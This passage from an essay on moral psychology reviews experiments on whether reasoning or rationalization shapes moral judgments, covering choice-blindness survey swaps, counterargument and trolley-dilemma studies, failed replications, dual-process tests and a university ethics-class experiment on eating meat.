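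Weak opinions explain more of the missed swaps. In Strandberg's experiments, people had been more confident about the answers they corrected (70 and 77 out of 100) than about those they accepted (56 and 58). In the Argentine online survey, people noticed about a quarter of the swaps when their opinion was mild, and far more when it was strong. But weak opinions cannot explain why people in the park missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers.

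Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who fail to defend an opinion never really held it, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no views on the most publicized moral questions of the day. A less drastic possibility is that many people see merit in both sides of these questions, and their ratings reflect how they happened to weigh the considerations when they filled in the form.

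Some participants may also have sensed the alterations without reporting them. The Argentine researchers showed people each answer and then asked how confident they were in it. Of the 816 participants who let both altered answers stand, 60% were less confident in both of those answers than in either unaltered one. If the alterations had made no difference, only about one person in six would have ranked the four answers that way.

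Part of the gap in confidence arose because the software had moved the altered answers close to the middle of the scale, where people tend to be less confident. But confidence in the altered answers was still lower than in unaltered answers from the same region, at 74 out of 100 against 80. Rieznik and colleagues attribute this to an unconscious process that monitors people's explanations of their own choices. A simpler explanation is that some people felt conscious doubt but did not think it was worth changing the answer.

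### Can invented reasons be useful?

Strandberg and colleagues argue that a person who adopts an opinion because someone tampered with her survey is responding sensibly to the evidence she has. People normally learn what they think partly by looking at what they have said and done, and a survey in one's own handwriting is usually good evidence of one's opinion. A participant who remembers one answer and sees another has conflicting evidence, so it is reasonable to settle somewhere between them. On average, participants' opinions a few minutes later were about halfway between the two answers.

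Fiery Cushman, who worked on several of the trolley studies, defends invented reasons more broadly in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He notes that habits, instincts and social norms cause much of what people do, without any reasoning about goals and consequences. After acting, a person works out what beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. These reasons are fictional because they did not produce the act.

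Cushman argues that the fiction can be useful because the habit, instinct or norm behind the act often contains information. Habits reflect what has worked for the person before, instincts reflect what helped her ancestors survive, and norms reflect what other people have learned. By asking what would make her behaviour reasonable, she turns some of that information into beliefs and goals that she can use in new situations. Cushman calls this kind of transfer between parts of the mind "representational exchange".

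Suppose Dana dislikes Robert because he has let slip small secrets over the years, none of which she remembers clearly. At lunch she condemns him out of dislike and cites the broken promise. She invented the reason, but it matches what caused her dislike, his failure to keep secrets, and it will help her decide whom to confide in. If she instead dislikes him because he got a promotion she wanted, the same reason doesn't reflect anything about him, and she may distrust a person who can keep a secret.

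The Lund experiments support only one part of this argument, that people sometimes adopt an opinion they have just defended. They cannot show that doing so is useful, because the experimenter or the software chose the answer, which therefore contained no information about the participant's habits or instincts.

Several of the published replies dispute that rationalization is useful. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalizing may give people access to intuitions they could not otherwise reach, but objects that Cushman has no good grounds for thinking the results are mostly right. Cushman infers this from the idea that rationalization must have evolved because it helped. A process that helps in some areas of life can still mislead people in many others.

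*Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) is more critical. To plan well, a person needs an accurate picture of the world and of herself, and rationalization typically adds errors to that picture. For example, a man who explains his heavy drinking as a fondness for company will plan his evenings around the wrong goal. Cushman's argument works best when the cause of the act was a good guide and the person correctly guesses what it was responding to. The 2020 paper's objection concerns cases in which she has a motive to guess wrong, as people often do when they make moral judgments.

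Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the phrase "useful fiction" but find it unclear whether Cushman thinks beliefs and desires are real. If talk of beliefs and desires is only a convenient way to describe behavior, then a moral reason worked out afterwards may be as good a description as one that came to mind beforehand.

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks researchers have made too much of the evidence for rationalization, as he argues in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. The swap experiments give his view some support, because people noticed about half of the swaps in most of the surveys and the Argentine voters kept their candidates. But a false answer still influenced opinions a week later, which counts against his view.

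Simon and Holyoak (2020) argue in *Ex ante coherence shifts* that rationalization also happens before the act. According to them, people distort the considerations while they are still making up their minds, so that one option looks clearly better than the others and choosing it seems rational to them.

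## Whether a good counterargument changes a moral judgment

The Lund researchers altered people's answers and left them to find the reasons. Other researchers leave the answers alone and give people reasons against them. If a person's reasons produced her verdict, a good argument against those reasons should weaken it more than a bad argument would.

Haidt's interviewer argued against participants' reasons in 2000, but Royzman's interviews showed that such pressure can make people give up reasons they still believe. In their 2023 studies outside the West, McHugh and colleagues presented the counterarguments by computer. Participants in three of their samples judged the push in the footbridge case before and after reading three rebuttals. The share who called the push wrong changed by less than five percentage points in each sample, and rose in one. Some people may have changed their judgments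 in opposite directions, which these totals would not show. The researchers also did not compare good arguments with bad ones.

### Two arguments for Julie and Mark

In the second experiment of *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), 142 people from Harvard's pool of study volunteers read the Julie and Mark story and then either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some rated the siblings' act immediately, while others first had two minutes to think.

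The strong argument persuaded more than the weak one among people who had time to think, but the strength of the argument made no difference among those who answered immediately. This interaction between argument strength and time to think was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the two factors did not explain separately.

The result mattered because Haidt had made this story his main example of a moral judgment that people keep after losing every reason for it. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers could have given way to the weak argument as well as the strong one, so including the weak argument helps rule out that explanation. The timing also seems to favour reasoning. If the strong argument had worked by instantly triggering a new intuition, the people who answered immediately should have shown the effect too. In his doctoral thesis, *Reason,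 Reflection, and Moral Change*, Paxton (2014) describes Haidt's view as the claim that reflection only appears to cause moral judgments, and reports six studies designed to address that claim.

Everyone in the experiment read an argument for the siblings, so we don't know how people would have rated the act without one. The two groups that had time to think may have differed because the strong argument persuaded people, or because the weak one annoyed people who had time to notice how bad it was. Noticing a bad argument also takes reasoning, but people can do it and still condemn the act. The groups also contained different people, so the experiment did not track whether anyone changed their mind.

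### The replications in Brno

Six psychology students at Masaryk University in Brno repeated the experiment for a methods course and registered their plan in advance (Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*). They translated the story and both arguments into Czech and asked students to answer on their phones at the end of lectures. They aimed for 352 people, which would give a 90% chance of detecting an interaction three-quarters the size of the original, and recruited 347.

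These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rated immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Rated after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument raised the average by about 0.15 points, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. The increase was almost exactly the same whether or not people had time to think.

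Two-thirds of the Brno students chose one of the two lowest ratings, and their average rating was well below the Harvard volunteers'. Herec and colleagues suspect that their sample was less liberal, with more settled views about incest, or that the Harvard volunteers were better at weighing arguments, but they measured neither politics nor reasoning ability. They also worried that students in a lecture hall might be afraid to call incest acceptable, although they had seated people apart and asked them not to look at each other's phones.

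When so many ratings are near the bottom of the scale, a weak argument has little room to lower them. This could hide a backlash, if a backlash produced the Harvard result. It explains less well why the strong argument didn't raise ratings more, because most of the scale was still above them.

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original paper, reports both this replication and a second one with 717 people. This time the strong argument made people significantly more accepting, but the effect was very small and did not depend on whether they had time to think. Both replications may well have picked up the same slight effect, but only the second had enough people to distinguish it from chance. The Czech researchers conclude that the interaction between argument strength and time to think either does not exist or appears only in certain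 samples or settings.

I favor the first possibility until someone finds such a setting. The original interaction was small, with a p-value of roughly .02 in a sample of 142, and two larger preregistered experiments failed to find it. FORRT also records two failed replications of the 2012 paper, at least one of which repeated its first experiment, on reflection before sacrificial dilemmas.

So the best-known evidence that people reason their way out of condemning Julie and Mark has mostly not held up. A small effect of argument strength remains, and it does not seem to depend on people having two minutes to think.

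### Choosing first, then reading the reasons

To test whether reasons change people's minds, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people dilemmas with two options and recorded their choices before showing them any reasons. People then read reasons for the option they had picked, for the other option, or for both. Most people kept their original choice.

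Ebrahim Ahmadi reports a similar experiment in an Iranian journal, under a Persian title that means roughly "moral decisions are unaffected by logical reasons". Few participants changed their decision after evaluating reasons for and against it, and their first decisions predicted most of their final ones. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better than the opposing ones.

That last finding may reflect the bias seen in the death penalty experiment, where students criticized only the studies that went against them. But people who chose an option because they found the reasons for it better would also rate those reasons higher, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they were biased.

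A choice between two options also misses smaller changes, because someone who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure will choose the same option again. And some of the people who switch might have switched without hearing a counterargument. Rehren (2020), in a thesis at Duke University, compared how stable people's answers to three kinds of moral question were over time, including questions about sacrificial dilemmas. When people's answers changed, it was hard to explain the change as a response to reasons.

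### Lists of arguments about the trolley

Corral and Rutchick (2023) used a rating scale and found that arguments changed people's judgments, at least in one dilemma. Their four experiments had about 3,600 participants, who judged the sacrifice in either the switch case, where most people accept it, or the footbridge case, where most reject it.

In the first two experiments, some participants read eight arguments against the verdict most people give, others read eight for it, others read four of each, and a comparison group read none. Participants ticked the arguments they were considering and then rated how permissible the sacrifice was.

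In the switch case, people who had read opposing arguments rated the sacrifice less permissible than the comparison group did, by at least about a third of a standard deviation. The balanced and one-sided lists had similar effects. In the footbridge case, the balanced list did not change ratings, and the one-sided list shifted them only in the second experiment.

Arguments for the usual verdict did not strengthen it in either dilemma. Corral and Rutchick suggest that this is because people had already thought of them. Participants who saw a balanced list did tick more arguments for the usual verdict than against it, about 2.1 versus 1.6 in the first experiment.

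The other two experiments tested timing. Participants who simply waited two minutes before rating the case gave the same ratings as those who answered immediately. In the switch case, reading nine opposing arguments lowered the ratings. Reading them and then waiting two minutes lowered the ratings further, from 4.38 to 3.94 out of 7 in the third experiment and from 4.34 to 3.73 in the fourth. Waiting before reading the arguments had no additional effect.

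This is the best surviving support for the idea behind the Harvard experiment, that people need time to take in an argument. It also helps explain why Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers gained nothing from being told to reflect. People left to themselves may mostly go over considerations they already have, so an unfamiliar argument followed by time to think does more than time alone. But Corral and Rutchick did not include weak arguments, so their participants may have responded to the number of objections rather than their quality.

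Participants who read a list of nine objections may also guess which answer the researcher wants. But if they had changed their ratings only to please the researcher, the footbridge ratings should have moved as much as the switch ratings, and they mostly did not.

Corral and Rutchick attribute the difference between the dilemmas to the strength of the intuition, which other research suggests is greater in the footbridge case. They acknowledge that they did not vary that strength. The direction of the opposing arguments could also explain the result, since people were given arguments against killing a man in the switch case and arguments that killing him is acceptable in the footbridge case. Arguments against killing may persuade more easily than arguments for it, however strong the first intuition was. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023)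 offers some independent support for this. Its three experiments found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but found no general shift towards or away from sacrificing one person for the greater good.

### A counterexample to one's own principle

In all of these experiments, someone else supplied the reasons. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, instead tested whether people's own verdict about a case would weaken their belief in a principle. Most people agree strongly that when lives are at stake one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives." Almost everyone also thinks that a surgeon may not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. The researchers expected people who hold both views to notice the conflict and become less confident in the principle.

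They recruited 195 people online one morning. Everyone judged six short stories. For half of the participants, the last story was the transplant case, and the others read a story unrelated to morality instead. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the principle on a slider, which had no numbers so that they would find it hard to remember and repeat their answer. The researchers invited them back about six hours later to rate it again, among other statements.

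Among the 67 people who came back, those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less in the morning than those who had not, by 0.79 standard deviations, which is a large difference for this literature. Six hours later the difference was still 0.59 standard deviations, and the decrease was not statistically significant.

A second experiment with 117 people who completed both parts gave a similar result. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read the transplant case would have agreed more with the principle about 80% of the time, both immediately and six hours later (50% would mean no difference). The researchers also added two groups whom they asked about the principle only in the evening. For them the figure was 67%, so people seem to have lowered their agreement even when nobody had prompted them to think about the principle that morning.

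Horne and colleagues contrast this with the death penalty research. People can reject or reinterpret outside evidence that contradicts a belief, but they can't so easily dismiss a verdict of their own. The contrast is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, because none of their participants received outside evidence.

There are other reasons for caution. Two-thirds of the participants did not return in the evening. Their morning ratings were similar to those of the people who did, but the tests came close enough to showing a difference that I would not rely on them heavily. People who rated the principle only in the evening may also have remembered the transplant case. Horne and colleagues think this unlikely, because people rarely recall an earlier problem when working on a new one. But a story about killing a patient for his organs is memorable, and a statement about saving the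 most lives in life or death situations is quite a strong reminder of it.

It is also unclear whether people changed a belief or learned what a sentence meant. Someone who agrees with "whatever means necessary" may be imagining a surgeon who works through the night. After the transplant case, she realizes the phrase covers killing and agrees less, though she never approved of killing. Horne and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but think people probably had acts like killing in mind.

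### A principle is easier to move than a verdict

The transplant story changed participants' general principle but not their verdict on any case, which is consistent with nine arguments barely changing people's view of the footbridge. Participants kept their verdict on the surgeon and revised the principle to fit it. Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophers also revised their principles to fit their verdicts, but the order of the cases had helped produce those verdicts. Nearly everybody shares the verdict on the surgeon, so revising the principle was reasonable.

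Suppose Dana believes that people should always keep promises about other people's health. A friend asks her to imagine a man who has promised not to tell anyone that his sister has stopped taking her insulin. Dana thinks he should call a doctor, and realizes that her rule needs an exception. She now agrees less with the rule, but still condemns Robert, who faced no emergency. Someone would need an argument about Robert's own case to change her mind about him.

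The strength of the initial judgment also matters, though researchers have mostly inferred it from the dilemma rather than measuring it in each person. People's judgments were hard to shift on the siblings and footbridge dilemmas, which provoke strong reactions, but people were more open to argument on the switch dilemma, which does not. Horne and colleagues expect their own method to fail too when someone holds a strong enough conviction or has already defended it in public. Such a person could deny that the case is a counterexample.

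### What Haidt's model already allows

Haidt can accept nearly all of this. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* points out to his critics that his model gives considerable weight to argument with other people, and an argument printed by an experimenter can count as that. Thinking about the argument for two minutes could count as private reflection. The trolley results are also close to what he would predict, since he expects reasoning to overturn mainly weak intuitions.

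The transplant experiments support his view even more strongly in one respect, because a quick verdict on a case overrode a general principle. In another respect they are harder to reconcile with it. He expects people to look for reasons mainly when somebody wants a justification, but the participants who rated the principle only in the evening had apparently adjusted it without being asked. Horne and colleagues conclude that the adjustment was spontaneous. That is evidence that people's moral beliefs respond to one another, but the adjustment may not involve moral reasoning, if reasoning means conscious, stepwise thinking.

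Of these experiments, the Harvard one came closest to separating an argument's logic from the intuitions it produces, because it compared a strong argument with a weak one. But readers may find an argument strong because of either its logic or those intuitions. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare arguments that are equally moving but differ in whether the conclusion follows, and see whether readers' verdicts track that difference.

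Haidt's claim is also about how often reasoning changes judgments, and none of these experiments sampled the arguments people meet in ordinary life. Participants read strangers' arguments on a screen, about people they would never meet. Haidt expects persuasion to work best between people who like each other, as when Robert's friend speaks up for him at lunch. The experiments leave out friendship, so they may underestimate how much people change their minds in conversation. They also can't show whether Dana would be responding to the argument or to the fact that her friend made it.

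## Time to think in moral dilemmas

Waiting two minutes, with nothing new to read, made no difference to how Corral and Rutchick's participants rated the trolley cases. The best-known theory of such cases, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, implies that time to think should matter. According to the model, people faced with a sacrificial dilemma feel a quick, automatic aversion to harming someone, and they also weigh the outcomes more slowly, with effort and conscious thought. The aversion supports verdicts based on rights and duties, which psychologists call deontological. The weighing supports the utilitarian answer, that it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several.

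Greene uses this to explain why most people think Denise may turn the train but Frank may not shove the man. Shoving someone provokes a strong aversion that weighing the outcomes rarely overcomes, whereas turning a train provokes little or no aversion. So on Greene's account, a person who accepts the shove has reasoned past an intuition, which Haidt thinks people seldom do.

If Greene is right, people should accept sacrifices less often, or more slowly, when something hinders their reasoning, and more often when something prompts it.

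### Distraction and hurry

Greene and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2008 with 82 people, using dilemmas like the footbridge case. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled past underneath. In the cognitive load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, Greene's team predicted that the digit task would make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both.

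The digit task slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow deontological ones. Greene and colleagues counted the delay as support for the model, and it does suggest that the two kinds of answer draw on different mental resources. But it is much weaker evidence that reasoning changes verdicts, because people accepted the sacrifice just as often with the task as without it.

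The delay has not held up well. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 311 people under load and found no delay. Other researchers have reported that load makes people accept fewer sacrifices, in one case with a large effect but only 57 participants. In contrast, participants in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* chose the utilitarian option more often under heavy load when the dilemma called for action, and load made no difference when it called for inaction.

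Suter and Hertwig (2011) used time pressure instead of distraction. In their first experiment, 67 students had to either answer quickly or wait before answering. The hurried students gave fewer utilitarian answers, as Greene's model predicts. Tinghög and colleagues also compared time pressure with a delay, among about 1,100 people, and found that the hurried group gave no fewer utilitarian answers.

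Time pressure also has a drawback as a test of reasoning, because hurried participants may miss part of the story, such as the fact that nothing else can stop the trolley, and so judge a different case.

### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton, Ungar and Greene's 2012 paper, which also contained the study of arguments about Julie and Mark, began with an experiment that tried to prompt reasoning with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers expected that solving these puzzles would teach people to distrust their first response, at least for the next few minutes.

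Participants solved the puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying sailor, because there isn't enough oxygen for everyone. In another, a mother hiding from soldiers can save the group only by smothering her crying baby. The third was the footbridge dilemma. People who solved the puzzles first rated the sacrifices 3.77 out of 7 for acceptability, compared with 3.25 for the others. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

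In the group that did the puzzles first, people who solved more of them were also more accepting of the sacrifices (a correlation of .39). The group that did the puzzles afterwards showed no such link. If clever people simply preferred utilitarian answers, the link should have appeared in both groups.

Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, reviews later attempts to replicate the experiment and adds his own, done for a Stanford course. Attie and Knobe repeated the experiment in 2017, and Fereday did so for the same course in 2019. Pereira suspected that Fereday's participants already knew the puzzles, so he used mostly new ones, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark (none, because it was Noah's ark). The only successful attempt in his review is a 2014 study by Paxton, Bruni and Greene, which used a version of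 *Sophie's Choice* and had 17 participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Paxton, Bruni and Greene, 2014 (a different dilemma) | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

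None of the differences in the last three rows is statistically significant, and two are in the wrong direction. Pereira, like Paxton and colleagues, left out a large share of his participants, mostly people who had solved no puzzles. When he included everyone, the puzzles-first group came out slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with the new puzzles, 63% of his participants found the questions at least somewhat familiar, so a defender of the original result could still argue that the puzzles hadn't made people reflect.

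### Sixty-eight studies together

A meta-analysis pooled 68 studies of this kind, with 14,003 participants. Some studies hindered reasoning with distracting tasks, time limits, or exhaustion from stress or lack of sleep. Others encouraged it with puzzles, enforced delays, or instructions to think carefully. In the table, *g* is much the same measure as the *d* in the disgust studies. A positive *g* means that people who could reason more accepted the sacrifice more, as Greene predicts.

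| Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge | 0.03 | -0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only studies with evidence that the method had worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Published studies, corrected for publication bias | -0.02 | -0.09 to 0.05 |

The overall effect narrowly misses statistical significance. If it is real, it is so small that a single experiment would need more than 8,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it, and the average study had fewer than 200. Greene has argued that only personal dilemmas, in which someone directly inflicts serious bodily harm, properly test his model, but the effect is no larger in those dilemmas.

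Greene's defenders can point to the studies that checked whether their methods worked, where the effect is small but distinguishable from zero. But it did not differ reliably from the effect in the other studies. The usual check was also just whether people took more or less time, and a person can spend extra time on a dilemma without reasoning about it. Researchers can turn off the written reasoning of some language models, but with people they can only try to make reasoning harder or easier. If these methods mostly fail, the early successes are no longer evidence for Greene's model either.

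The null result counts against Greene's model, in which reasoning favours a particular verdict, but it doesn't settle Haidt's dispute with Kohlberg's followers. Reasoning might still change many verdicts if it leads some people to accept the sacrifice and about as many to reject it. Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, so they would have missed such changes.

### A fast answer, then a free one

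Bago and De Neys (2019) asked the same people twice. Their method, the two-response paradigm, comes from research on logic problems, and *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning among French speakers, describes it in detail:

1. The participant briefly sees a grid with four dots in it and has to remember the pattern.
2. She then answers the problem before a deadline, which was three seconds for the logic problems.
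3. She picks out the dot pattern from four options, which shows whether she kept it in mind.
4. She answers the same problem again, with no pattern to remember and no deadline.

The load and the deadline are meant to prevent deliberation during the fast answer. If people reach utilitarian verdicts by correcting a first reaction, those who finally accept the sacrifice should mostly have rejected it at first.

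In four studies, people who accepted the sacrifice in their final answer had already accepted it in their fast answer more than 70% of the time, so most utilitarian verdicts did not begin as deontological ones. Bago and De Neys conclude that people can have both utilitarian and deontological intuitions, and that the verdict depends on which is stronger.

Earlier work supports the same conclusion. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, gave people dilemmas in which the two considerations conflicted and others in which they agreed. People who rejected the sacrifice were less confident and found the decision harder when there was a conflict. Cognitive load did not weaken this reaction, so they seem to have noticed what they were giving up without having to deliberate.

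The method has limits. Reading a dilemma takes some thought, and participants may have compared five deaths with one while reading. They may also have repeated their first answer to look consistent, which would make correction seem rarer than it is. Some who switched may have been fixing a slip made in a hurry, which would have the opposite effect.

A final answer that matches the first doesn't show that the thinking in between had no bearing on it, either. Suppose Dana condemns Robert within three seconds while trying to remember a pattern of dots, and condemns him again after ten minutes of thought. She may have spent those minutes collecting arguments against him. Or she may have asked herself whether the promise covered this situation, and would have changed her mind if the answer had been no. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to give her a reason to change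 her mind and see whether she did, as the counterargument studies tried to do.

Greene accepts part of the criticism in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023). He agrees that sacrificial dilemmas do not involve a conflict between a fast process and a slow one, and writes that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision". He still thinks that separate emotional and rational processes conflict in these cases, and relies mainly on studies of people with brain damage. For example, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accept more sacrifices like the one in the footbridge dilemma. Haidt had written in 2001 that such patients judge hypothetical dilemmas normally. The 2007 finding suggests that a missing emotional response can change a moral judgment, but the patients presumably did not reason more than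 other people.

De Neys (2020) also argues, in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, that it is a mistake to treat deliberate thinking, or "System 2", as correct by definition, an assumption that often accompanies dual-process theories. Even if deliberation did lead people to accept the shove, that would not show that shoving is right.

### Thinking about reasons

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma cannot show whether someone who rejects the sacrifice cares about the rule against killing, gives little weight to the numbers, or prefers to do nothing whatever is at stake. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated these influences with dilemmas that vary whether the benefits of acting outweigh the costs, and whether a moral norm forbids the act or requires it, as the norm of helping people in need might. Someone who cares about consequences will change her answer when the benefits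 change, someone who cares about norms will change it when the norm changes, and someone who just prefers to do nothing will decline to act in every version.

When Gawronski and colleagues tested people under cognitive load with this method, people became more inclined to do nothing but showed no sign of paying less attention to consequences. In a standard trolley case, this preference for inaction would look like a shift toward deontology. In his lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, Butterfill notes that this study and Bago and De Neys's each conflict with the dual-process theory and seem to conflict with each other. He finds it hard to identify a view that fits both sets of results.

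Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski later used the method in the three experiments that found people more sensitive to moral norms after thinking about reasons. The experiments, described in Kara-Yakoubian's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025), had 165, 249 and 503 participants, who each judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions.

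The greater sensitivity to norms appeared in all three experiments, but people became more responsive to consequences only in the second. Their preference for inaction weakened in the first experiment, strengthened in the second, and did not change in the third. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their *intuitions*, and their verdicts did not follow norms more closely. The time people took did not account for the greater sensitivity to norms.

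This is some of the better evidence that deliberation changes moral judgments, because the result appeared three times and the comparison with thinking about intuitions suggests that effort alone probably doesn't explain it. The result also conflicts with Greene's model, in which people use reasoning mostly to weigh outcomes.

But it isn't clear that people found good reasons and followed them, because the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about. A norm such as "don't lie" is easy to put into words, so someone who knows she ought to have a reason may choose the verdict that is easiest to defend. In that case the need for a justification influenced the verdict, which gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt's account of post hoc reasoning suggests but a smaller one than Kohlberg had in mind.

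### Harmless acts

Nearly all of this research concerns killing one person to save others. Jaquet and Cova (2021) tried to extend it to four other topics, including harmless violations of moral norms and how much people owe to strangers in need. *Cognition* retracted their paper, *Beyond moral dilemmas*, later that year, so its results can't count as evidence. The paper reported five studies that used cognitive load, a time limit, puzzles and instructions to reflect. It claimed that its strongest support for Greene's model came from harmless acts, where people seemed to need more mental resources to conclude that nothing wrong had happened.

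The remaining evidence on harmless acts gives the idea little support, since distraction did not change people's judgments in McHugh and colleagues' dumbfounding experiment.

### People who think more

Researchers have also compared people who reflect a lot with people who reflect less, without trying to change how they reason. These results are more consistent. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, ran eight studies with 4,204 participants in total and measured reasoning with questionnaires, problem-solving tasks and brain anatomy. People who were better at reasoning, and people who were more willing to do it, gave more utilitarian answers.

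To test whether good reasoners are just less troubled by hurting people, Patil and colleagues in several studies added dilemmas where the harmful act would do more harm than good. Someone who simply doesn't mind causing harm should accept those acts too. The good reasoners showed a stronger preference for the better outcome, but their aversion to causing harm was no weaker than other people's.

Other researchers doubt that the link comes from utilitarian reasoning. Gouiran and Cova (2024) argue in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* that most studies ask only whether the sacrifice is acceptable, whereas a utilitarian thinks it is the best option or even a duty. When Royzman and colleagues separated these judgments in 2015, people who did well on the reflection puzzles were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional, and no more likely to call it required.

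Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people are more lenient about wrongdoing in general. In two studies, with 455 and 428 people, more reflective participants were less harsh on people who committed minor offences in stories that involved no moral trade-off. This leniency partly explained why reflective people were more accepting of the sacrifice in moral dilemmas. Intelligence doesn't explain the link between reflection and utilitarian judgment, because Bostyn and colleagues found across three studies in *Bright mind, moral mind?* that it was unrelated to utilitarian judgment.

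None of this work can show that reasoning causes the verdicts, because nobody assigned people to be reflective. Reflective people differ from others in many ways, and any of these differences could explain their verdicts. In Pereira's data, for example, participants who were more familiar with the dilemmas accepted the sacrifices more (a correlation of .30) and also scored higher on the puzzles (.33). Someone who has taken a philosophy course may do both even if her puzzle-solving has no influence on her verdicts. Pereira also found that people who took longer over the survey accepted the sacrifices slightly less.

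A reflection test also measures how a person usually thinks, which may not be how she thought about a particular case. Gouiran and Cova cite a 2018 paper by Ward and King on harmless violations such as having sex with a dead chicken and then eating it. People with a more reflective style found these acts more acceptable, even when they had to answer under a time limit, so their greater tolerance probably did not come from extra deliberation about the case. They may have thought about such questions years before, as Pizarro and Bloom would suggest, or they may always have been harder to shock.

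## A university class on the ethics of eating meat

Reflective people may be more tolerant because they thought about moral questions years ago, but comparing them with less reflective people can't show that. A more direct test is to give people an argument and see what they do weeks later, when nobody is asking for their moral judgment.

### Why conduct is a harder test

Someone who has just read an argument can usually guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and marking that answer on a scale is easy. Skipping a burger is harder, and a student buying lunch three weeks after a class is probably not thinking about the researcher. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments in which people watched a 20-minute film. Even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not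 change what they ate.

Ethics professors show a similar gap. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the trolley surveys of philosophers, and Joshua Rust asked professors about eating the meat of mammals. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that almost 60% of ethicists thought it wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. But the ethicists reported eating meat about as often as the others. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found ethicists no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails, returning library books or keeping in touch with their mothers.

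People can condemn an act without avoiding it, so conduct is hard to change. They can also change what they do for reasons unrelated to argument, such as wanting to fit in, so a change in conduct doesn't by itself show what caused it.

### Meat or charity

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for advocating vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying the arguments, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of his results with professors.

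They chose meat partly because Californian students' opinions about eating it vary a lot and are probably unstable. Most philosophers who write about factory farming also agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is at least morally better, so good arguments should move students toward that view if they have any effect.

Graduate teaching assistants led weekly discussion sections of up to 25 students. For one week, about half of the sections discussed eating meat and the rest charitable giving. Students could not know in advance which topic their section would get. In the spring term, the researchers scheduled most sections in pairs at the same hour and raised the enrollment limits gradually, so students sorted themselves almost at random. They could not do this in the autumn term. The teaching assistants picked their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat sections was a vegetarian.

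Students in the meat sections read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer greatly and that enjoying the taste doesn't justify the suffering. They also received a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, which a third of them watched to the end. They then discussed both sides of the question for 50 minutes. The charity sections had the same kind of class, with an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Taking a philosophy class therefore can't by itself explain any difference between the groups.

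About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Among students who had watched no part of either film, the figures were 38% and 27%. The teaching assistant seems to have mattered too, since agreement ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's.

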